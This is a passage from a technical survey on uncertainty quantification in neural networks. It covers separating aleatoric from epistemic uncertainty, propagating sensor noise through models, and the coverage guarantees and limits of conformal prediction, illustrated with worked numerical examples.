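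In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found a strong correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across many image classification methods. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 or more between the two for nineteen methods. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

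The second score adds little when the two are this highly correlated. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues give an example with 500 test questions and a method whose two estimates had a correlation of 0.85. They set a threshold on each estimate, which divided the questions into four groups. 395 of the questions were low on both estimates or high on both, so one threshold would have sorted most of the questions the same way.

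The correlation does not show whether the estimates are wrong, because inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty may really have more epistemic uncertainty too. Finding out requires the true values.

### A definition of the true values

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define them from the position of someone who has seen only a limited sample of data. Many functions from input to answer are still plausible. The posterior risk of a prediction is its expected loss averaged over those functions, each weighted by its probability given the sample. For squared error, this gives

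R(x) = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)] + (m(x) − a(x))².

Each plausible function has an average answer μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for the noise in the answer. The expectation and the variance are taken over all the plausible functions, m(x) is the mean of μ(x) over them, and a(x) is the model's prediction.

The first term, the Bayes error, is the aleatoric part because it would remain even if we knew the true function. The other two terms, the spread of the plausible functions and the deployment gap, form the epistemic part. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction that the data allow. The two epistemic terms add up to the average regret, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the term.

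Suppose a model predicts that a journey will take 23 minutes. The times of such journeys have a variance of 4, and the functions that fit the data predict 20 minutes on average, with a variance of 1 between them. The three terms are 4, 1 and (20 − 23)² = 9. Their sum, the posterior risk, is 14, of which 1 + 9 = 10 is epistemic.

Now suppose that all five networks in an ensemble predict 23 minutes. The variance of their predictions, which is used as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, is then 0. If the ensemble's noise estimate is correct, its estimate of total uncertainty is 4, less than a third of the true risk.

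The noise estimate may be wrong as well. Training fits it to the squared errors on the training data, so if the networks are also off by 3 on similar training examples, the estimate will approach 4 + 9 = 13. The total would then be nearly right, but the 9 would count as irreducible even though a better model could avoid it.

Other definitions leave out one of the epistemic terms. Many Bayesian methods count only the spread, which they measure using the model's own assumptions about which functions are plausible. Another approach compares the prediction with the one true function. If the true average for this journey happened to be 22 minutes, the epistemic uncertainty would be only 1, although nobody could have known from the data that the prediction was so close.

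### Seventeen methods against known answers

Nobody knows the full set of plausible functions for a real problem, so Wizgall and colleagues took inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the answers themselves, using a function drawn at random from a known distribution and adding known noise. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute which functions remained plausible after training. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which combined the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training sample.

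The rank correlation between a method's estimate and the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The best two methods on both were a version of SNGP with an added output for noise, and VLGP, a Gaussian process that models the average and the noise separately. The worst two were an evidential network and a method in which a second network predicts the first one's errors.

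For every method, the epistemic estimate matched the spread of plausible functions better than it matched the whole epistemic risk. The methods tend to miss the deployment gap, as the five agreeing networks do. A developer would most want to know about this part of the risk, because it comes from a fault in the model rather than a shortage of data.

The tests also support the distance constraints in SNGP. Adding spectral normalization to four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network raised the correlation between their estimates and the true epistemic risk by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, another way of constraining a network, raised it by at most about half as much. Spectral normalization did not help deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

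All the tasks were regression problems, and the results depend on how well the invented functions resemble real ones. The ranking of methods changed little between the three families, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Red wine and white wine

If epistemic uncertainty measured novelty, the methods that estimate it best should also be best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. To test this, Wizgall and colleagues trained methods on chemical measurements of white wines, again with invented answers, and checked how well each method's epistemic estimates separated red wines from new white ones.

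Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and distance from the training data separates the two almost perfectly. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they sorted the wines by Mahalanobis distance into 20 bins and kept equal numbers of red and white in each. This left about 134 wines of each colour, and distance no longer separated them. The table gives the AUROC for both tests.

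| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| True spread of plausible functions | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

When all the wines were included, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did for estimating the true epistemic risk. When distance was equal, the two rankings were barely related. SNGP and VLGP fell almost to chance, and the deep ensemble came first.

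The matched red wines were more uncertain than the white wines. Where the researchers could calculate the true spread exactly, it was 1.36 times as high for the reds. The ensemble's typical estimate was 1.49 times as high for the reds, while SNGP's was only 0.85 times as high. But SNGP tracked how the true spread varied among white wines much more closely than the ensemble did. A developer who used only one of these tests to choose a method would have picked the one that did poorly on the other.

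The last two rows of the table show that the matched wines are recognisably different, since a classifier that had seen examples of both colours separated them with an AUROC of 0.954. The true spread, which is the epistemic uncertainty of a perfect learner, reached only 0.643. An input can be clearly novel without the answer being much more uncertain, so even a perfect epistemic estimate would detect novelty poorly here. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers, as described in the previous section. The wine experiment covers a single shift, and Wizgall and colleagues present it as an illustration.

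It also shows that adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one made most of the neural networks worse at detecting red wine, which is one good reason to keep the two separate. For a Laplace network with spectral normalization, the AUROC on all wines fell from 0.982 to 0.735 because noisy white wines then scored as unfamiliar.

### Combinations that a small ensemble cannot produce

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some of the coupling between a classifier's aleatoric and epistemic estimates follows from arithmetic. Suppose five networks choose between two classes and each is completely certain, so the aleatoric estimate is 0. They can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives an epistemic estimate of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any value in between requires at least one network to be less certain,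 which raises the aleatoric estimate.

This limit affects confident predictions most. Suppose the ensemble gives "80" an average probability of 1%, which makes the total uncertainty 0.08 bits. The epistemic share is largest when only one network gives "80" any probability and the others give "50" a probability of 100%.

| Networks in the ensemble | Probability of "80" from the doubting network | Largest possible epistemic share |
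|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

An ensemble of five networks that is 99% confident on average will therefore always show more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. With N networks, the impossible combinations of aleatoric and epistemic estimates all have an aleatoric estimate of at most 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five networks. Christensen and colleagues prove where the boundary between possible and impossible combinations lies for two classes. For more classes, its location is a conjecture that their simulations support.

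The limit helps to explain epistemic collapse, the tendency of larger networks to show less epistemic uncertainty even when their training data have the same gaps. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out three classes each time. Larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. The aleatoric estimate was often better at detecting the missing classes, although the epistemic estimate is the one meant to reflect gaps in the training data.

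Using more networks raised the epistemic share. Small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average, which usually explains part of such a rise, but the researchers approximately corrected for this. They do not claim that the boundary is the only cause of collapse. They credit Kirsch with another explanation, that a large network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself, so separately trained copies disagree less.

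The limit applies to entropies calculated from a finite set of outputs, but not to the variance in SNGP, which comes from a formula instead.

### How much of the correlation is real

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate to some extent, because a model learns less from noisy data. The average of n measurements with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n around the true value. With four measurements, raising the noise variance from 4 to 16 raises the variance of the average from 1 to 4.

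In Wizgall and colleagues' invented tasks, the true noise and true spread had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The table compares this with the correlation between each method's own estimates. The last two columns show how far each method's correlation exceeds the true one, first counting only the spread as epistemic and then including the deployment gap.

| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess, spread only | Excess, with deployment gap |
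|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential decision trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Most methods show about as much correlation as they should when judged by the spread, but all of them show too much when judged by the whole epistemic risk. The result also depends on outside information, the true functions, which are known only in a simulation.

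The evidential methods do not reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In the regression version, the network outputs a total uncertainty T and a number ν that divides it into an aleatoric part, Tν/(1 + ν), and an epistemic part, T/(1 + ν). If T is 12, a ν of 1 gives 6 and 6, while a ν of 3 gives 9 and 3. Both divisions can imply exactly the same distribution of answers, so the training labels cannot determine which is right. The division instead depends on a penalty in the training, which pushes ν down harder where the data are noisy. This raises the epistemic estimate in the same places as the aleatoric one.

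Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, cite a proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must correlate. On this view, a better test is orthogonality, which roughly means that changing one source of uncertainty should change only the estimate for that source. Toure and Stephens add that no current method fully achieves orthogonality.

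For their own outside signal, they deliberately add false labels to the training data. They tested an epistemic measure that approximates mutual information and divides it among the classes. When they trained the whole network from scratch, the new measure responded less to the false labels than mutual information did. When they started with a pretrained network, both measures did much worse. It is hard to say how small the ideal response would be, since false labels also leave the model with less to learn from.

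### Training each estimate on its own signal

Another way to address the correlation problem is to derive the two estimates from different outputs. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CREDENCE. The system first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then derives its final answer from them.

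Five small sets of added parameters each estimate the probability of every concept. The lowest and highest estimates form an interval, known as a credal set, and the variance among the five estimates is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output gives the aleatoric uncertainty. It is trained on reviews labelled by several people to predict how much they disagreed.

On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate from the smallest version of the system correlated with human disagreement at 0.74, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary deep ensemble. Its epistemic estimate correlated with errors at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. The system was slightly less accurate than the ensemble, at 68.2% compared with 71.1%. On a dataset with 28 emotions, the two correlations were only 0.18 and 0.09.

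Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues train both estimates. The aleatoric output predicts the entropy of the human votes. If three of five people call a review positive about the food and two answer "unknown", the target is 0.97 bits. The epistemic output predicts the size of the network's errors, which it is trained to do on labelled examples. The two outputs share no trainable parameters, and the researchers prove that training one does not affect the other.

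On the restaurant reviews, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for a deep ensemble. But training penalized that correlation. Without the penalty, it was between 0.12 and 0.23 in 24 runs, still far below the ensemble's. A correlation near zero may be too low if the true quantities are related, as they were in the regression tasks of Wizgall and colleagues.

The new aleatoric estimate correlated with human disagreement much better than the ensemble's did (0.74 against 0.41). This is expected because the new estimate was trained on human votes. The gain in finding errors was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.68.

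The separation also made the four groups of test questions nearly equal in size. The network was right on 76% of the questions with low uncertainty of both kinds, and on 83% of those with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues would send the second group to a person for review, although the network answered it best. High aleatoric uncertainty there meant that a question had several defensible answers, not that the network was unreliable.

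One output is trained on votes and the other on known errors. Unknown kinds of input have neither, so this training provides no information about novelty. These systems can separate ambiguous inputs from ones the model gets wrong, as long as both resemble the labelled examples. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between input risk and reliability.

### Sorting faces by the reason for doubt

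Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, come closer to testing that distinction. They trained an ensemble of five networks to recognize eight facial expressions and used the standard entropy decomposition to split its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Ten people had voted on the expression in each photograph. The networks learned only the expression with the most votes, and the researchers used the disagreement among voters to check the aleatoric estimate. They added noise, blur and other corruptions to the photographs to check the epistemic estimate.

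Each estimate did slightly better at its own task. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, compared with 0.59 for the epistemic estimate. For detecting corrupted photographs, the average AUROC was 0.599 for the epistemic estimate and 0.587 for the aleatoric one. Both estimates rose when the photographs got worse.

The researchers then gave the system a rule with two thresholds. The system rejects a photograph if the epistemic estimate is high. If only the aleatoric estimate is high, it reports the face as ambiguous. Otherwise, it gives its answer. With the epistemic threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted photographs, the system kept 18% of the clean but ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a single threshold on softmax confidence.

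Inoshita and Ueno point out that this is 1.8 times as many. But rejecting 70% of all photographs at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate was therefore more likely to reject a clean, ambiguous face than a corrupted one, which is the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. Softmax confidence was better at detecting photographs with the centre of the face covered. It was also better at rejecting the answers most likely to be wrong, with an area under the risk–coverage curve of 0.073 against 0.086 for the epistemic estimate.

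Finally, Inoshita and Ueno tested the ensemble on photographs from another collection. Its accuracy fell from about 86% to 71%, so the error rate roughly doubled. The epistemic estimate barely distinguished the new photographs from the old, with an AUROC of 0.538. The researchers consider this desirable, because the new photographs were ordinary faces and a system should not reject them all. But an operator who relied on the estimate would have had almost no warning of the extra errors.

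## How does a defect in the input reach the prediction?

A sensor's contribution to a prediction's error depends on how strongly the model's output responds to the reading. Even a poor sensor does little harm where the output barely changes with the reading, but a small measurement error can outweigh every other source of uncertainty where the output changes steeply. Dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not show how much of the error comes from the sensor.

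### Three sources of variance

Suppose a network predicts the temperature of an electric motor from the current flowing through it. The true current is ζ, but the sensor reports x = ζ + e_x, where e_x is the measurement error. The actual temperature is y = f(ζ) + e_y, where f is the true relation and e_y covers everything else that affects the temperature. The network has learned f(x) + m, where m is its own error. If e_x is small, the curve is nearly straight over that distance, so f(x) ≈ f(ζ) + s·e_x, where s is the slope. Subtracting y from the prediction leaves an error of

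s·e_x + m − e_y.

If the three errors are independent and average zero, their variances add:

total variance ≈ s²σ_x² + σ_m² + σ_y².

Suppose each extra amp raises the temperature by 3 degrees and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 amps. The sensor then adds 3² × 0.2² = 0.36 to the variance of the prediction. If output noise adds 0.25 and disagreement among the models in an ensemble adds 0.04, the total variance is 0.65, and the sensor accounts for 55% of it. If each extra amp raised the temperature by only 1 degree, the sensor's share would be 12%.

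Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, point out that the output noise belongs in the sum when predicting the next observed value, but not when estimating the underlying relation f(ζ). Without the output noise, the variance in the example is 0.40.

When there are several inputs, their errors may be related. If the output has a slope of 3 for one sensor and −3 for another, independent errors contribute 0.72, but an error that both sensors share cancels out. The formula also misses constant errors. A sensor that always reads 0.2 amps too high raises every prediction by 0.6 degrees without adding spread.

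*A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (2024) states that the input and model variances can be added if the inputs and the network's weights are uncorrelated. This condition fails when a forecasting model uses its own output as its next input, because the same model error enters at every step. Over ten steps, errors with variance v produce a total variance of 10v if they are independent, but 100v if the same error repeats. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, therefore track the correlation between the forecast and the parameters. When they described the forecast with a single Gaussian, its variance still grew rapidly until the predictions became unstable, so they instead represent the forecast as a cloud of points and periodically redraw the points.

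### Where the linear rule breaks

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has a corner where the slope changes abruptly. An example is the function max(0, 3x), where the true value of x is assumed to vary around the reading with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Reading | Variance from the linear rule | Exact variance |
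|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

At −0.1 the slope is zero, so the linear rule gives zero uncertainty, although the true value has a 31% chance of lying beyond the corner. At 0.1 the rule overstates the variance because it leaves out the flat part.

The average output changes too. At a reading of −0.1 the function returns 0, but its average over the possible true values is 0.12. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates the same effect in a trained image classifier, whose average output for noisy copies of an image differs from its output for the clean image.

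A classifier's decision boundary causes a more dangerous failure. Suppose a network separates "30" signs from "80" signs at a feature value of 0, and its confidence in "80" is 1/(1 + exp(−50x)). At x = 0.3, the confidence exceeds 0.999999, and the curve is so flat that the linear rule predicts a typical change of only 0.000003. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes the feature across the boundary 6.7% of the time, changing the network's answer to "30".

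Sampling avoids the problem by drawing many possible true inputs from the sensor's error distribution, running the network on each, and recording the mean and spread of the outputs or the share of runs that give each class. It can require a lot of computation because the error of the estimate falls only with the square root of the number of samples. In *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, Thompson and McCrory (2026) measured this on a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells. Going from a thousand samples to a million reduced the typical error in the mean from 0.0022 to 0.00007, a factor of about 32. They also derived exact formulas for the mean and variance, but these apply only to networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian input noise, and they leave out model uncertainty.

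For deeper networks, Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, replace the single Gaussian with a mixture. Their method splits a Gaussian into smaller pieces where necessary, guided by a measure of distance between distributions. They report highly accurate output distributions on a wide range of datasets and networks, with a reasonable amount of computation compared with sampling. Kofnov et al. (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, instead calculate upper and lower bounds guaranteed to enclose the output distribution.

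The linear rule may also work better in a whole network than these small examples suggest. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) found that the rule gave accurate statistics even for large input errors. The test network mapped one smooth function to another and used "leaky" ReLUs, which keep a small slope below zero. A classifier near its boundary is a harder case, so a developer should compare the rule with sampling before relying on it there.

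### When the network has already absorbed the noise

The motor calculation assumed that the network had learned the true slope from accurate readings. But training data often come from the same kind of sensor that the system will use. The network then learns a flatter slope, and its estimate of output noise already includes the sensor's error.

The slope flattens because measurement error spreads the readings out sideways without spreading the temperatures. For a straight line, the learned slope is the true one multiplied by

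λ = 1/(1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²),

where σ_range is the standard deviation of the true inputs. If the true currents have a standard deviation of 0.4 amps, λ is 0.8 and the learned slope is 2.4 instead of 3.

Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested whether this effect also occurs in neural networks. A network with over 4,000 parameters learned the relation y = 2x from 1,000 noisy examples. The slope of its predictions was about 0.9 of the correct value when the true inputs varied three times as much as the noise, 0.5 when they varied equally and 0.1 when they varied 0.3 times as much. These values match the formula for a straight-line fit. According to Ting, neither more data nor better labels would remove the effect, and stronger regularization did not change it. Using many inputs that carry the same signal does reduce it, because their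 independent errors partly cancel.

The second effect can lead a developer to count the sensor's noise twice. In the motor example, the flatter line's errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.54 on readings from the usual sensor. A network that learns to predict its own output noise will learn 0.54, not 0.25. If the developer then adds the sensor's contribution, 2.4² × 0.2² = 0.23, the total is 0.77.

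The developer needs a correction only if the sensor changes. If the standard deviation of the sensor's noise doubles to 0.4 amps, the developer should add only the variance from the extra noise, 2.4² × (0.4² − 0.2²) = 0.69, for a total of 1.23. Without the correction, the network would still output 0.54.

Ting treats the flatter slope as a bias to remove, but it also gives the best straight-line predictions from readings with the usual noise. On the same readings, the true slope would give a variance of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the flatter slope. The flatter slope does worse at the extremes. When the current is 1 amp above average, the motor is 3 degrees hotter than average, but the network predicts only 2.4 degrees on average, which matters if the system is meant to detect overheating. The flatter slope is also wrong for a less noisy sensor.

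To recover the true relation, Ting's method treats the true training inputs as unknowns and estimates them together with the network's parameters. It minimizes

Σ (y − f(ζ))²/σ_y² + Σ (x − ζ)²/σ_x²,

so the estimated inputs ζ can move away from the readings, at a cost that depends on the sensor's precision. With one input and noise as large as the signal, this raised the slope of the predictions from about half the correct value to nearly all of it. With three related inputs, it raised it from about 0.2 to 0.7.

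Martin and Elster use a similar model to estimate uncertainty. As they attributed more noise to the input, the network's estimate of output noise fell, which is direct evidence that the ordinary network's estimate had included sensor noise. They also measured coverage, or how often the true curve lay within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction, which should be about 95% of the time. With the strongest input noise, coverage on a simple curve was 91% for their model and 72% for an ordinary network. On a harder function with five inputs, coverage was 79% for their model and 42% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's intervals included only model uncertainty, so they did not account for errors in the reading.

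These methods need information about the sensor that the training data may not provide. When Martin and Elster let the network learn the amount of input noise, the estimate often shrank to zero, so they fixed the ratio between input and output noise in advance. An engineer can get the noise level from a calibration certificate or from repeated measurements of the same object, but no certificate gives the error caused by snow on a camera. Kläs considers propagation suitable for structured data from calibrated sensors with known errors.

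Some developers train the network to include sensor error in its predicted variance. *Low-Order Flow Reconstruction and Uncertainty Quantification in Disturbed Aerodynamics* (2025) does this by adding random noise to pressure readings during training. This works without a separate propagation step, provided that the artificial noise resembles the real noise.

### Combining input, data and model uncertainty

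*Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) estimates all three kinds of uncertainty with one procedure, which propagates the input noise through each of several versions of a network, using either the linear rule or sampling. With N input samples and M versions, sampling takes N × M runs, while the linear rule takes about M.

Sampling and the linear rule were both tested on Two Moons, an artificial dataset in which two crescents of points form the classes. Training used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tests raised it to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The part of the total uncertainty labelled "input uncertainty" should have risen most. With sampling, it rose, but so did the other parts, and the boundary between the classes became noisy. With the linear rule, the boundary stayed clear, but input uncertainty barely changed and epistemic uncertainty rose instead.

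Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues conclude that input noise becomes epistemic uncertainty after passing through the model. A simpler explanation is that their formulas define the epistemic part as an average of variances, which in the linear version may include the variance from the sensor. They acknowledge that more data do not reduce input noise, so an operator who responded to the high epistemic estimate by collecting more training examples would waste effort.

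*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (2025) instead calculates how much each uncertain quantity, including the model's own error, contributes to the variance of the output. It does this by fitting a polynomial to the output as a function of these quantities. In an example with five inputs, two of them caused 39% and 47% of the variance and the model caused 12%, so measuring those two inputs better could reduce the uncertainty much more than improving the model. With calculations at only 13 points, the method gave a standard deviation within 0.6% of the result from 100,000 random samples. However, the example had only six uncertain quantities, while an image has thousands of pixels.

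### What happens as corruption grows

A network's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls. Suppose a single feature averages −1 for 30 speed-limit signs and +1 for 80 speed-limit signs, where 30 and 80 are the limits shown. The standard deviation is 0.5 in each class, and the two signs are equally common. The network has learned the correct probabilities for these conditions, but then the camera gets noisier.

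| Standard deviation of the feature | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% |

The noise moves some signs across the boundary, but it moves others further from it, where the network is most confident. Average confidence rises slightly between the last two rows. The members of an ensemble trained on the same clear images would probably agree, so the epistemic estimate would stay low. If the system knew the new noise level, it could recalculate the probabilities, which would lower its average confidence to 69% and restore calibration but not accuracy.

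In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) gave each network a second input that described the noise level of the first. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they trained with a noise level of 0.1 and tested with levels up to 0.3. Only the ensemble and Flipout, a method that treats the weights as random, clearly became less confident as the stated noise increased. Monte Carlo dropout barely responded. The results for calibration error were inconclusive.

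On Two Moons, training with several noise levels made most methods ignore the second input. This may be because the networks received the original data points unchanged. A higher stated noise level therefore did not make the correct class harder to predict, and training did not push the networks to lower their confidence. Kläs described a related problem in 2018, which is that knowing an image has low resolution does not help a network recognize the object, so training tends to discard that information even though it would help estimate the uncertainty. One remedy he mentions is a separate model for the uncertainty.

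The ensemble's good result fits Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison under dataset shift, mentioned earlier. But confidence has to fall by as much as accuracy does, so a drop in confidence alone is not enough.

Whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise together depends on the method and the kind of corruption. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added noise of 2%, 4% and 6% to the temperature and load readings fed to a model that predicts how insulation ages. The aleatoric estimate rose at each step, while the epistemic estimate stayed roughly stable. In Inoshita and Ueno's experiment on faces, both estimates rose. The insulation study presents its result as a sign of proper calibration, but showing that would require comparing the estimates with the actual errors.

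### Tests that can tell the causes apart

An engineer can look for the cause of an error by changing one thing at a time, since the uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify it. The table shows the variance formula's predictions for the motor, assuming the network learned from accurate readings and model variance falls in proportion to the amount of training data.

| Change | Sensor | Output noise | Model | Total |
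|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Average four readings | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Use a perfect sensor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Use four times as much training data | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Measuring again is usually the easiest test, and its first step, comparing the predictions from repeated readings, needs no labels. If the current is steady and the predictions have a variance of about 0.36, random sensor noise is reaching the output as expected. If they hardly vary, the random noise is small, but the readings may still share an error, just as ten pictures taken through the same dirty lens can all produce the same wrong answer.

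A second sensor can reveal a shared error of this kind, as long as it does not have the same fault. In the motor example, the difference between the predictions from two independent sensors should have a variance of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, or a standard deviation of 0.85 degrees. A difference of 3 degrees would therefore be suspicious, but finding out which sensor was wrong would take a third sensor or a known reference current. Agreement between the sensors does not show that the model is accurate, because both predictions come from the same network and contain its error.

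Restoring the input means cleaning the lens, fixing the lighting or replacing the sensor, then repeating the prediction on the same object. If a wrong answer becomes right, the defect probably caused the error. If the answer stays wrong on a clear picture, the cause is more likely the model or its scope. Restoring the image with software gives weaker evidence, because a program that sharpens a blurred sign may fill in the wrong digit.

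A developer can test for gaps in what the model has learned by adding training data. If errors on a rare sign fall after more examples of it are added, the uncertainty was at least partly epistemic. If they don't, the cause may be sensor noise, real ambiguity or a network that cannot represent the relation. The new examples should have the same noise as the old ones. Otherwise errors could fall because the model learned a slope better suited to the sensor, as when retraining on noisy readings reduced the error variance for the motor from 0.61 to 0.54.

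Gawlikowski and colleagues count measurement noise as data uncertainty that a network cannot learn to correct. But averaging four readings removes three quarters of its variance, so the noise is irreducible only for someone who has to work with the reading they were given.

None of these tests detects concept shift, because repeated pictures, a second camera, a clean lens and more training data from before the change will all support the old answer. Detecting the error requires examples labelled after the change.

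## What can be guaranteed when the inputs change?

The scores described so far estimate how reliable a prediction is, but they do not guarantee how often a system will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, provides a guarantee by giving a set of possible answers that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled cases used to determine the size of the sets.

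### Split conformal prediction

The version that suits deep networks best is split conformal prediction, because it does not require retraining the network. Suppose a clinic wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model f on one part of the labelled data.
2. Keep other labelled cases for calibration, here 99 patients, and give each a score. For a numerical prediction, the score is usually the size of the error, R_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|.
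3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the allowed miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

If q is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class. If q is 0.9, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.1. TRUECAM uses a conformal method to build its sets of possible cancer types.

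The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because training did not use the 99 calibration patients or the new one, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. If its rank is 95 or lower, at most 94 calibration scores are smaller, so it is no larger than q and the interval contains the true value. The probability of this is 95/100, or possibly higher if scores are tied.

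With fewer than 19 calibration cases, step 3 requires a score beyond the largest one, so the interval has to be infinite. Even with 99 cases, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a formula for how much the coverage from a single set can deviate from that average. With 99 cases, about one calibration set in ten could give true coverage below 92%. With 9,999 cases, that threshold rises to 94.7%.

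### Why each patient cannot have the same guarantee

The guarantee also holds only on average over patients. If the intervals cover the true value for 98% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 68% of the rest, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that coverage could even be zero for patients under 25, if high coverage of older patients made up for it. The basic method is prone to such uneven coverage because it uses the same q for everyone, which makes the intervals too wide for predictable patients and too narrow for unpredictable ones.

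A patient would prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like them. Vovk, building on a similar result by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. For numerical predictions, such a method would have to return an infinitely large set at least 95% of the time. For classification, each class would have to be in the set at least 95% of the time, so a classifier with 40 kinds of road sign would have to return at least 38 of them on average.

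Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. It compares the real population with a second one that differs only at x₀, an input with zero probability of occurring in the calibration data. In the second population, every possible answer at x₀ is equally likely, so 95% coverage there requires sets that contain at least 95% of the possible answers on average. Calibration data from the two populations have the same distribution, so the method must treat x₀ the same way in both, and its sets must be equally large in the real population. A method that returned every answer 95% of the time and no answer otherwise would also achieve 95% coverage, with sets no larger on average.

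Tibshirani and colleagues also show that any method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction, so switching to another kind of method would not avoid the problem. A stronger assumption about the data can avoid it. For example, the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the true relation is linear and the errors are Gaussian with constant variance. The problem also doesn't arise for inputs that recur exactly, because the clinic could calibrate on identical cases. There are only finitely many possible digital photographs, but the proof gives almost the same bound if each one is very unlikely to recur.

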